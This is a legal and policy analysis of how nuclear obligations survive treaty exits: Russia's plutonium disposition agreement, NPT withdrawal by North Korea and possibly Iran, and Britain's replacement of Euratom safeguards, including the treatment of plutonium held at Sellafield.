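The answer depends partly on whether Russia was entitled to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot denounce a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. An agreement that was to last until both sides had finished a task does not look like one that either could leave at will. Russia would have a better argument based on the American change of method, if that was a material breach, and a weaker one based on changed circumstances.

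Sources also disagree about whether the agreement was ever in force. IPFM maintains that it was not, because Russia never officially published the June 2011 ratification law, which could take effect only after publication. The State Department's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.2* (2010) gives 13 July 2011 as the date the 2010 protocol entered into force.

The American position is stronger under international law. Article XIII made entry into force depend on the two governments notifying each other that they had completed their national procedures. A state that has given such a notice cannot normally avoid its obligations by citing a defect in those procedures. Whether the agreement entered into force still matters, because it applied provisionally from the day of signature. If it never entered into force, Russia could end its provisional application by notifying the United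 States that it did not intend to become a party.

If Russia had no right to leave, the whole agreement still binds it, so it must dispose of the 34 tonnes and cannot put them into weapons. If it did have the right, its duty to dispose of the plutonium has ended, and the survival clause does not apply as written. The United States could argue that a pledge meant to last after the agreement is fully carried out should also last after one side withdraws, since the danger is greater when the plutonium is still there. This is sensible policy, but the clause lists the kinds of termination it covers, and a court might hesitate to add another.

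Article 70 would do little to preserve the pledge either, because even on the broad reading it would cover only plutonium that had already reached a disposition facility.

### The decree, and who can check it

The remaining candidate is point 3 of the 2016 decree. IPFM considers its legal status unclear but concludes that it appears to remain in force, since neither the denunciation law nor any known later decree has revoked it. The more natural interpretation is that the decree uses the agreement to identify the plutonium, and the 34 tonnes are no harder to identify now than in 2016. Someone could still object that no plutonium "falls under" an agreement that Russia has left.

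However, a decree is an order to Russian officials, and the president can replace it without asking the United States. It would bind Russia internationally only if Russia had meant it as a promise to other states. In 1974, the ICJ held that France had bound itself in this way through public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Russia also used its decree to reassure other governments. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, drew attention to it at the United Nations that October, according to the press report *Diplomat says decision to suspend Russia-US plutonium treaty not to affect disarmament* (2016). But the argument that the decree binds Russia rests on one ambiguous verb and a speech about it, whereas France had made a series of clear statements about its future conduct.

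No outsider has a right to check whether Russia complies. Neither the decree nor the denunciation law gives foreign inspectors access. Article VII of the agreement provided a right to inspect, but under the monitoring annex that right began only when plutonium arrived at a fuel fabrication plant. So even if the agreement still binds Russia, American inspectors could not demand to see plutonium in its original store. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in Russia either, because it requires IAEA safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons.

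Russia has little reason to break the pledge, since it has far more weapons-grade plutonium than it needs. If the plutonium stays out of weapons, that will be weak evidence that the decree kept it out.

It is also uncertain whether the United States will dispose of its 34 tonnes. In October 2016 it said that it remained committed to doing so, according to Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US* (2016). By January 2025 it had sent about one tonne of diluted surplus plutonium for burial in New Mexico, according to a timeline by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. That May, President Donald Trump ordered officials to stop most of the dilution and offer the plutonium as fuel for advanced reactors. The United States has made a unilateral promise of its own, recorded in the preamble to the 2000 agreement. In 1995, President Bill Clinton announced the removal of 200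 tons of nuclear material from the American stockpile and directed that it never again be used in a weapon.

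## What remains after withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the fuel treaty between A and B ended, B still had to admit IAEA inspectors because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if B leaves that treaty too, its general duty to accept inspections ends, even for reactors and material that other members sold it on the assumption that it would stay. North Korea, in 2003, is the only state that has announced a withdrawal and gone through with it. A withdrawal bill was before Iran's parliament in September 2026.

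### Why inspections depend on membership

The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves inspection procedures to separate agreements. Article III requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in the member's peaceful activities. Article 26 of the standard text ties the agreement's duration to membership in the treaty. Iran's version, quoted in *Iran and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis 2006), remains in force "as long as Iran is a party" to the treaty.

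Article X of the treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and describe the events, but it does not need anyone's approval. The treaty has no clause that keeps obligations in force after a member leaves.

Suppose B has a reactor that A supplied and an enrichment plant that it built itself. B gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January. Its obligations stay the same until 1 April, when its pledge not to make nuclear weapons and its comprehensive agreement both end. Inspectors then lose their general right to count the uranium still in the enrichment plant.

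Item-specific safeguards agreements, the older kind based on INFCIRC/66, do not depend on membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in INFCIRC/66 the IAEA called it only "desirable" for an agreement to continue safeguards on plutonium produced from supplied material, and some agreements, such as the one for Tarapur, had fixed terms. The IAEA's Board of Governors addressed this in 1973 with a formula, GOV/1621, that the supplier guidelines later adopted. The formula ties an agreement's duration to the supplied items and material, so a state cannot escape such an agreement by leaving the treaty. However, it was a guide for new agreements and did not change those already signed.

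When a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement enters into force, its older item-specific agreements are suspended, which avoids two sets of inspections of the same reactor. *Evaluation of Fall-back Safeguards Mechanism on the State Party Withdrawing* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the fallback safeguards that should apply if the state then leaves the treaty. The comprehensive agreement lapses, and the suspended agreements take effect again. If one of these had transferred a supplier's inspection rights to the IAEA and the state refuses to let the IAEA apply it, those rights return to the supplier. The last fallback is the nuclear cooperation agreement itself, which may require the two governments to arrange inspections between themselves.

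According to an IAEA comparison of the two types of safeguards agreement, an item-specific agreement lets inspectors verify that the listed items do not further "any military purpose". A comprehensive agreement allows submarine reactors. After B leaves the treaty, A's reactor could therefore be under a stricter pledge than before, while B's own enrichment plant could be under none.

### Could some inspection rights survive anyway?

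Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that withdrawal makes a "clean break" between a state and the IAEA. His argument has four steps:

1. Under Article 26, the comprehensive agreement ends when membership ends.
2. A state is responsible only for breaching obligations that bind it at the time.
3. A state that turns inspectors away after a valid exit therefore breaches nothing.
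4. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention does not change this, because it releases a departing state from further performance.

Joyner also interprets Article 70 in the leaving state's favour. Members often receive reactors, material and training because they are members. In his view, paragraph 1(b) protects the state's right to keep what it acquired this way, so it has no general duty to dismantle or return it. If a supply agreement requires return or continued safeguards, that duty continues under that agreement.

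One of the opponents he cites is A. F. Perez, who published an article on the question in 1994. Perez found no principled way to limit the right to withdraw and accepted that the IAEA's general right to apply safeguards ends with withdrawal. But he argued that the IAEA can still carry out a special inspection, an extra visit to resolve a particular suspicion, if it asked for the inspection before the exit and the inspection concerns something the state did as a member. The IAEA made the request under the agreement while it was in force, so the right to that inspection had already arisen and Article 70 preserves it. Perez added that any other result would defeat the purpose of the treaty, since a state could leave as soon as inspectors became suspicious.

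Joyner's first step is correct but does not answer Perez, because Article 26 sets when the agreement ends and Article 70 governs what happens next. His second step assumes that no obligation survived, which is the point in dispute. Article 70(1)(b) preserves both rights and obligations, so it can't protect only the state that leaves.

Perez's argument also has a difficulty, because opening a building to inspectors looks like further performance of a treaty obligation. The International Criminal Court held Burundi to a similar duty, but under an express clause that the safeguards agreement lacks. There is a respectable legal argument that a request made before withdrawal survives it, but almost none for a request made afterwards.

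Responsibility for earlier breaches is less disputed. The treaty's members agreed at their 2010 review conference, as the Security Council had in 2009, that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left. Joyner accepts the principle but doubts that it has much effect. He thinks that before 2003 North Korea had arguably violated only its safeguards agreement, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, argues in *Defining Noncompliance* that breaking a safeguards agreement also violates Article III of the treaty. Carlson's view is more persuasive, because Article III contains the duty to accept those safeguards.

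Joyner's doubts about remedies are harder to answer. If B hid ten kilograms of plutonium while it was a member, it is unclear which states B injured or what they could claim. They might ask for restitution, which would mean putting the plutonium under the safeguards that should have covered it all along. No court has ordered this, and a state that left to keep the plutonium would be unlikely to agree to a hearing.

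### North Korea's long exit

In 1977 North Korea accepted item-specific safeguards on a Soviet-supplied research reactor and on a critical assembly, a small installation for studying chain reactions, under an agreement the IAEA published as INFCIRC/252. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty required a comprehensive safeguards agreement within 18 months, but North Korea's did not enter into force until April 1992. INFCIRC/252 was then suspended.

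Inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003), the agency called for a special inspection in February 1993, after North Korea refused access to two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused the inspection, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In June, just before the three-month notice period ended, it "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal.

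For the next nine years North Korea was still a member but claimed a special status that let it decide which inspections to allow. In May 1994 it unloaded its five-megawatt reactor so hastily that inspectors lost the chance to work out the fuel's history and so determine whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in earlier years. That June it also left the IAEA. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement was still binding, because membership of the agency is separate from membership of the treaty.

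In October 1994 the United States offered North Korea two thousand megawatts of new reactors in exchange for a freeze at five nuclear facilities. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson 2020) reports that inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear site continuously until 2002, where they monitored the frozen facilities and applied safeguards to the research reactor and three other installations. They had no right to search elsewhere for undeclared facilities, including any used for enrichment. The arrangement collapsed after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme.

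North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect on the 11th, on the basis that almost all of the notice period had already run in 1993. Nothing in Article X allows a state to pause its notice and resume it a decade later. But if North Korea had to give new notice, its withdrawal would have taken effect about three months later, so the flaw in its notice mainly affects the date.

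Nobody has settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The IAEA maintains that it cannot decide who belongs to a treaty it is not party to. Carlson notes that it asked the members for guidance and got none. Kirgis reports that the IAEA's board and the states at the 2005 review conference treated the comprehensive safeguards agreement as still in force, while Carlson writes that it lapsed. In February 2003, a month after the announced exit, the board found North Korea in "further non-compliance". That finding fits either view, because North Korea had broken the seals and expelled the inspectors while it was still a member.

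If the comprehensive agreement did lapse, INFCIRC/252 should have come back into force, but it has remained dormant. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new plan North Korea negotiated with the IAEA, and monitored the same five facilities until April 2009. North Korea did not let them apply safeguards to the research reactor, although it was one of the two installations INFCIRC/252 had covered since 1977. After the inspectors left, North Korea tested its second nuclear weapon.

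Reviving INFCIRC/252 would not have stopped the weapons programme, because the agreement covered Soviet-supplied equipment and North Korea had built the five-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant itself. Fallback safeguards protect a supplier from contributing to a bomb, but they are much less useful against a state that can make its own fissile material.

### Proposals to close the gap

Lee and colleagues recommend that states sign item-specific agreements in advance, as a backup in case the comprehensive agreement ends. States with enrichment or reprocessing plants would go first, along with those that have no older agreement to fall back on. The agreements would cover home-built plants if the state listed them. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, has argued for the same kind of backup, which he calls "irreversible" safeguards in *Securing Irreversible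 IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole* (2015). The legal mechanism already exists and needs no amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but signing is voluntary, and the states most likely to leave the treaty have the least reason to sign.

Suppliers can also sell on the condition that the buyer returns the goods if it leaves the treaty. In 2008 the United States and South Korea proposed that every state stop nuclear trade with a country that left. South Korea also wanted the country to eliminate what it had acquired as a member or send it back to the supplier. In principle, this would deny a departing state the benefit of its membership. But suppliers would face the same problems of transport, storage and cost that have discouraged them from using the right of return in bilateral agreements, and the departing state would be a less cooperative partner.

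The Security Council took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It encouraged suppliers to demand a right to the return of supplied items if a customer left its safeguards agreement, and urged them to require that safeguards continue in that event on those items and the material made with them. Suppliers have no duty to follow these recommendations, but the terms become binding if they write them into their own agreements. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", which commits it to discuss the notice but not to reach a particular result.

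Three months earlier the Council had been much firmer with North Korea. In Resolution 1874 it used its binding powers under the UN Charter, demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and decided that it must abandon its weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. Goldschmidt wants the Council to adopt a similar binding rule in advance for any state that leaves the treaty after the IAEA has found it in breach. The Council would then decide on a general principle before any permanent member had an ally to protect. Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* also concentrates on deterring withdrawal.

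Lawyers disagree about whether the Council has this power. Joyner thinks that ordering Iran to rejoin the treaty would exceed it, because treaties rest on consent. Kirgis thinks that the Council could find a threat to peace and require Iran to cooperate with the IAEA, whether or not its withdrawal was lawful. These views are partly compatible, since the Council could order inspections without ordering anyone to join a treaty. Such an order would also rest on consent, because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The larger obstacle is political, since any of the five permanent members can veto an order, and North Korea has disobeyed the one it received.

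Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, object to new conditions on withdrawal. They regard Article X as a sovereign right that the treaty's members cannot narrow by declaration at a review conference. They also see the treaty as a bargain, and complain that the nuclear-armed states have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. Joyner shares some of this view and warns that a state may leave if it no longer gets the benefit of the bargain. The objection is convincing against a rule that would stop a state from leaving or punish it merely for doing so. It is weaker against conditions on supplied goods, because the buyer agreed to them when it bought the goods and remains free to leave the treaty.

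### What Iran would still owe

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1974. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A memorandum in June allowed 60 days for talks on a final settlement, and that period ended on 17 August. By then, some members of both the government and parliament supported leaving the treaty. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by AGSI, a research institute in Washington, quotes a member of parliament who said on 22 August that a withdrawal bill was under consideration.

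Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 20 September a member of parliament submitted a proposal for an emergency vote, the Egyptian news site Veto reported. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had ruled out an exit. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating the matter could harm the country.

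By 23 November several bills were ready. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass one urgently as soon as the leadership decided to leave the treaty, according to the Azerbaijani site Haqqin.az. A law alone would not end Iran's duties, because Iran would still have to give notice under Article X and wait three months, during which inspectors would keep all their rights.

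They may not be able to use those rights. Zerkalo.az reported that the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in September 2025. While Iran is a party to the treaty, it breaches its safeguards agreement each time it refuses a required inspection. Withdrawal would prevent new breaches of this kind but would not erase the old ones.

Iran would have a stronger case than North Korea had that "extraordinary events" justified withdrawal, as Article X requires. North Korea complained about a US-South Korean military exercise and alleged that the IAEA lacked objectivity. Iran could cite attacks on its nuclear sites, which are plainly related to the subject of the treaty. If Iran's withdrawal were valid, its duties would probably divide as follows.

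| Duty | After withdrawal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Ends as a treaty duty | The pledge binds only members |
| IAEA inspection of all nuclear material | Ends | Article 26 of the comprehensive agreement |
| A special inspection requested before the exit | Disputed | Perez's argument against Joyner's |
| Responsibility for earlier breaches | Remains | Article 70, though the remedy is unclear |
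| Safeguards under any suspended item-specific agreement | Should resume, for the listed items only | The agreement does not depend on membership |
| Conditions attached to foreign supplies, such as Russian fuel for the Bushehr power station | Remain for as long as each agreement provides | Separate agreements with suppliers |
| Binding Security Council resolutions | Remain if they are in force | The UN Charter |

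The last row may matter most. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a 30-day process to restore earlier resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA. The resolutions were due to return in late September, but Iran, Russia and China deny that they are back in force. If they are, Joyner was wrong to conclude that a withdrawal would remove every international rule on Iran's development of nuclear weapons. New measures could pass only if Russia and China voted for them or abstained. According to Izvestia, neither country supports an Iranian exit.

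Rezaei also said that Iran was still committed to a religious decree against nuclear weapons issued by its late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future". The decree, like Putin's on plutonium, is a domestic rule that gives other states no right to inspect anything.

The biggest gap in inspections would be at the enrichment plants Iran built itself. No supplier's conditions cover them, so apart from the disputed UN resolutions, Iran's duty to admit inspectors there depends on its membership in the treaty. Iran might accept a backup agreement for these plants in return for sanctions relief, as India accepted safeguards without a fixed term at Tarapur when it needed new fuel. If Iran left the treaty before making such an agreement, other governments would have to bargain for access one facility at a time, as they did with North Korea.

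## How nuclear obligations were carried over when Britain left Euratom

When Britain left the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which runs safeguards and nuclear supply for EU states, it did not want to escape any of its nuclear duties. It had more than three years to prepare, but the transition was difficult because Euratom, not Britain, had made many of the promises and employed many of the inspectors who checked that they were kept.

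Most of the risk was at Sellafield, the site in north-west England that holds nearly all of Britain's separated civil plutonium. Britain held 140.9 tonnes at the end of 2024, 24.1 tonnes of it foreign-owned, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. The figures show who owns the plutonium but not which suppliers' conditions apply to it, and a batch owned in one country can carry conditions set by another. Japanese spent fuel is one example. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the US Department of Energy told Congress in August 1978 that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and the United States approved the transfer.

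Suppose a can of plutonium at Sellafield came from Japanese fuel of this kind, and an American plant had enriched the uranium. A Japanese power company owns the plutonium, a British site stores it, and the United States has a say over what happens to it.

### What Euratom did for Britain

Euratom's inspectors checked the accounts and stocks of British civil sites. The IAEA could also inspect them under a three-way agreement with Britain and Euratom that entered into force on 14 August 1978. *BREXATOM* (2019) explains that this was the first "voluntary offer" agreement, in which a state with nuclear weapons accepts safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of it and chooses which facilities to open. If Britain had left Euratom with no replacement in place, Euratom's inspectors would have had no authority at Sellafield, and Euratom could no longer have carried out its part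 of the three-way agreement there.

Euratom also formally owned much of the plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain. Article 86 of its founding treaty makes such "special fissile materials" Euratom's property, while Article 87 gives the companies that hold them an unlimited right to use and consume them. This makes little practical difference to a member, but after exit an organisation that Britain did not belong to would have owned material in British stores and reactors.

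The third gap concerned suppliers. The United States had traded with Britain under its agreement with Euratom, and Britain now needed new agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. Britain's departure removed its territory from Euratom's agreements with these suppliers without terminating them, while material supplied earlier was still in Britain. A survival clause in the US-Euratom agreement would have been little help, because it would have bound Euratom, which no longer controlled that material. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention has the same weakness, since it preserves rights between the parties to a treaty and the United States was never a party to the Euratom Treaty.

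Britain also had a commercial reason to act. American law bans exports of reactors, their critical parts or their fuel without a 123 agreement. In a July 2018 impact assessment, the UK government warned that parts of the nuclear industry that relied on trade would be unable to operate if nothing replaced Euratom's safeguards.

### The withdrawal agreement

Britain left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply there until 31 December (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *UK SSAC and safeguards post Brexit*, 2020). Euratom's inspectors therefore kept working in Britain for 11 months after it left. Articles 79 to 85 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2020) set out what would happen when this transition period ended.

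Article 80 makes Britain solely responsible for handling the nuclear material on its territory in line with applicable treaties. Article 81 requires Britain to run a safeguards regime with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's.

Article 82 matters most for the can. It requires Britain to ensure the fulfilment of any specific obligations that Euratom had accepted from outside states on items in Britain, "or otherwise identify appropriate arrangements in agreement with the third country". Britain thus promised Euratom that it would keep Euratom's promises to the United States. This protected Euratom, which might otherwise have been held responsible for plutonium it could no longer inspect. The United States gained less because it had not signed the withdrawal agreement and so would have struggled to enforce Article 82.

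Under Article 83, Euratom's title to the material passed at the end of the transition period to whoever already had the unlimited right to use it, so a British operator became the full owner of plutonium that it had long treated as its own. Euratom kept some powers where the holder was in an EU state. If a German utility had the right to a can at Sellafield, Euratom could still have it deposited in a store that the European Commission can supervise, or contract to supply it to someone else, and the German authorities would have to authorise its export to a non-EU country. These powers may affect little German plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) estimates that Germany has less than one tonne of separated plutonium abroad. The powers do not cover the Japanese company's can, because they apply only to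 holders in EU states.

Under Article 84, Britain took over Euratom's safeguards equipment on British sites and paid the EU its book value. Article 85 confirms that Britain is ultimately responsible for spent fuel and radioactive waste it generated that was in an EU state when the transition ended. This responsibility depends on the material's origin, whereas responsibility under Article 80 depends on its location.

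### New inspectors and new agreements with suppliers

In 2017, the government asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, to build a British safeguards system. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 to provide the legal powers. On 7 June 2018, Britain and the IAEA signed a new voluntary offer agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. According to Utility Week, the IAEA kept its right to inspect all British civil nuclear facilities. Both agreements took effect at 11 pm on 31 December 2020, when the transition period ended.

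The agreements with suppliers had to be ready at the same time, and the American one had to be signed well in advance because the US Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a 123 agreement, and long adjournments do not count. Britain and the United States signed theirs on 4 May 2018, more than two and a half years before they needed it.

Greg Clark, the business secretary, told Parliament in February 2019 that Britain had concluded every replacement agreement it needed for trade to continue, including those with the United States, Canada, Australia and the IAEA (Hansard, *Thursday 14th February 2019*, 2019). Britain already had its own agreement with Japan, so it did not have to negotiate one from scratch.

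A replacement agreement may differ from the original in ways that show up only later. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the US-Euratom agreement renews automatically every five years after April 2026. The US-British agreement has no renewal terms, so when it ends on 31 December 2050, the two governments will need a new agreement and another review by Congress. Without a new agreement, the American conditions on the can will depend on the survival clause.

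### The agreement with Euratom

Britain also needed a treaty with Euratom itself, because British and European companies trade nuclear material, equipment and services. This agreement came last, in December 2020, alongside the trade deal with the EU. There was no time to complete the approval procedures before the transition period ended, so the two sides applied it provisionally at first.

The UK-Euratom agreement lasts for 30 years and then renews automatically for ten years at a time, unless one side gives at least six months' notice before a period ends. Neither side has a general right to leave earlier. Either may suspend or end cooperation after a serious breach by the other, but only after consulting the other side and giving it time to remedy the breach.

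The survival clause, Article 24(3), applies after suspension, termination or expiry "for any reason" and is much longer than the one in the US-British agreement. It preserves the peaceful-use pledge, safeguards, physical protection, controls on transfers, limits on enrichment, and the consent to reprocessing that each side has given the other. Unlike the US-British clause, it also preserves binding arbitration at either side's request and a duty to take "all appropriate precautions" to keep information confidential.

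These duties continue "so long as any item subject to those Articles remains" in the other side's territory or under its control. Items include technology as well as material and equipment. The agreement has a test for when nuclear material stops being covered, and both sides must accept the IAEA's finding on it. Equipment stops being covered when it is no longer usable for nuclear purposes. Technology has no such test. Unless the holder lawfully passes it on, it stops being covered only under criteria set by officials or by a joint written decision, so some of the surviving duties could last indefinitely. This partly solves the problem of applying a clause tied to physical goods to knowledge, although EU states may choose not to place technology under the agreement at all.

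The list of surviving articles omits Article 19, which sets up the Joint Committee, yet the surviving articles require disputes to go to that committee before arbitration. A tribunal would probably treat the committee as continuing for that purpose, since the arbitration clause would otherwise be useless. The drafters could have avoided the argument by including Article 19 in the list.

The right of return is also ambiguous. Article 22(5) lets a supplier demand its items back after "suspension or termination of this Agreement". The article's title refers only to serious breach, so Britain could argue that an ordinary decision not to renew doesn't trigger the right. Euratom could reply that paragraph 5 has no such limit. Article 22 survives, so the dispute could arise years after the agreement ends.

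### Material that arrived before 2021

A new agreement preserves old duties only if it covers old material. The UK-Euratom agreement does not cover old material automatically. Its main rule covers items that one side transfers to the other, if the supplier gives written notice and the recipient confirms it will hold them under the agreement. Nobody would have given such notice for German fuel sent to Sellafield in the 1990s, because Britain and Germany were both in Euratom then.

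Older items can come under the treaty in two other ways. Officials can identify them through "administrative arrangements", which the British and European authorities agree and can amend in writing, or the two sides can add them after discussion in the Joint Committee. This is flexible, and perhaps unavoidable after decades in which material moved freely, but nobody can tell from the treaty alone which of Sellafield's older plutonium it covers. The treaty also covers plutonium produced by using covered items, and leaves the details to the same arrangements.

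The Japanese company's can came to Britain from outside Euratom, so the agreement probably does not cover it unless the two sides have added it. Its rules come from elsewhere:

| Rule on the can | Before 31 December 2020 | Afterwards | How the rule continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and accounting within Britain | Euratom | ONR | New British law |
| IAEA safeguards | Agreement of 1978 with Britain and Euratom | UK-IAEA agreement signed in 2018 | Replacement |
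| American conditions | US-Euratom agreement | US-British agreement | Replacement, with Article 82 in reserve |
| Conditions agreed with Japan | UK-Japan agreement | UK-Japan agreement | By itself |
| The Japanese company's right to the plutonium | Existing right | Existing right | Article 83(4) of the withdrawal agreement preserves it |

### What kept the duties going

The agreement with Japan continued because Britain had made it in its own name, but almost all the other obligations needed a new treaty, a new statute or an express provision in the withdrawal agreement. The duties continued without a visible break because the replacements took effect as soon as the old rules ended.

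Article 82 was a useful precaution in case an agreement with a supplier was late or failed to cover material delivered years before. Britain would still have had a duty to Euratom to fulfil the old conditions or settle the matter with that supplier. The article resembles a survival clause that the parties write on departure, when they know what material exists and where it is.

The delay to Britain's exit, originally planned for March 2019, also helped. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019) says the government had taken every step necessary to be ready by then. That is plausible for the treaties with suppliers but less convincing for the whole system. In January 2020 ONR was still building up its capacity in accounting, inspection and assessment, and there was no treaty with Euratom yet. Under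 the *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, the rules on operators' accountancy and control plans were not due to start until 1 January 2021. If Britain had left on the original date, the conditions on the can would probably have continued, but with a less prepared inspectorate.

The other governments had good reason to cooperate because they wanted the same duties and trade to continue. Replacing the agreement also worked at Tarapur, where India needed fuel, but North Korea offered its former partners no such bargain. The British case is therefore good evidence that states can preserve a complicated set of duties through a friendly exit. It provides little evidence about what happens when the departing state wants to be free of those duties.

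### What the new system cost, and how well it works

Early on, ONR estimated that a British system would cost £10 million to set up, including software for reporting to the IAEA and supplier states, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. A later estimate for the whole transition was £29.2 million to £31.0 million, though the two figures may not cover the same work. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's cost estimates, reported that ONR would bear nearly all of the later amount, for a new IT system and for recruiting and training inspectors.

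The government paid the running costs for the first 15 months, and since April 2022 ONR has recovered most of them from operators. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) compared the results with the original forecast, which had put the costs at £63 million more than the benefits over ten years. The forecast cost to businesses was £1.3 million in total, but most of the operators that gave a figure reported spending between £400,000 and £900,000 in two and a half years. At £400,000 each, four operators would exceed the forecast for the whole industry. The department warned that some of these figures might include the new fees.

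The department concluded that the regulations had been "broadly successful", but it had little evidence on whether they matched Euratom's system. In its questionnaire, 55 percent of respondents thought the regulations had been moderately successful at matching it, and 33 percent very successful. The review's percentages are all consistent with only nine respondents, who were the regulator and the companies it regulates. Better evidence is that the IAEA was still able to reach its safeguards conclusions for Britain in 2021 and 2022.

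Operators complained most about the accountancy and control plans, which Euratom had not required. They found the plans expensive to maintain and were unsure how much detail ONR wanted. An earlier review of ONR had found that newer inspectors sometimes treated guidance as a checklist.

By 2025, the system was mostly in order. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* lists 20 on-site inspections by ONR, of which 18 needed no formal action and two led ONR to seek improvements. The IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites. ONR also processed the extra reports that Britain owes under its agreements with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom, and the government sent them on. For the United States, these reports may be an improvement on Euratom's one-page annual report.

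ONR still had to explain to the IAEA why sites' own records differed from the reports it submitted. It blamed a mismatch between the British rules and the reporting format in the IAEA agreement. Britain had copied part of its system from Euratom, and until 2026 it used Euratom's format for describing the design of facilities. This made the start smooth because operators could keep using forms they knew, but the IAEA used a different format.

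Amended regulations took effect in July 2026, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026). They remove the leftover transition rules and replace Euratom's form with the IAEA's. Operators unanimously supported removing the rules but wanted more time to switch forms, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026). The government extended the changeover from two years to three. Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) records an estimated cost to business of £200,000 to £300,000.

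The amendments also closed a gap in enforcement. ONR can impose special accounting rules on a particular facility, but breaking them was not an offence until 2026. In the House of Lords, Earl Russell asked why the government had taken seven years to correct this, and the minister replied that the correction had required new regulations. The gap may have done little harm, since ONR had not imposed any such rules by the 2023 review.

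Operators must now keep their accounting records for 30 years instead of five, a less noticed change that could matter more for the can of plutonium. Under the old rule, an operator could have discarded the records from when the plutonium arrived, even though a supplier's conditions still applied to the material. The new rule covers only records that still existed when the amendments took effect.

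### How the duties on Sellafield's plutonium might end

In January 2025, the government tasked the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Sellafield, with immobilising Britain's entire stock of separated civil plutonium, which means locking it into a stable solid form for eventual disposal. Workers have already treated some plutonium residues this way, according to *UK achieves first plutonium milestone*, published by the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing. If the decision applies only to plutonium that Britain owns, it covers about 116.8 tonnes.

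The Japanese company's can may therefore have a different future. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), the plan is to turn Japan's plutonium in Europe into reactor fuel there and use it in Japan. No Japanese power station loaded new fuel of this kind in 2025. An approved transfer to Japan would normally end Britain's duties over the can.

Moving a can of plutonium within Sellafield could also end the IAEA's inspection of it, because the IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from a list Britain has offered, and the can's new store might not be on that list. Britain and the IAEA have agreed to add a new store to the list by the time a plant starts repackaging the plutonium in 2028, so that the quantity under IAEA safeguards does not fall.

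Britain's voluntary offer also allows it to withdraw material from safeguards. Its notifications for 2025 involved only radiation shielding and small quantities for uses such as calibrating instruments, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Withdrawals for 2025 from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025*. The American no-military-use pledge is a separate restriction, so withdrawing the can from safeguards would not entitle Britain to use it in a weapon.

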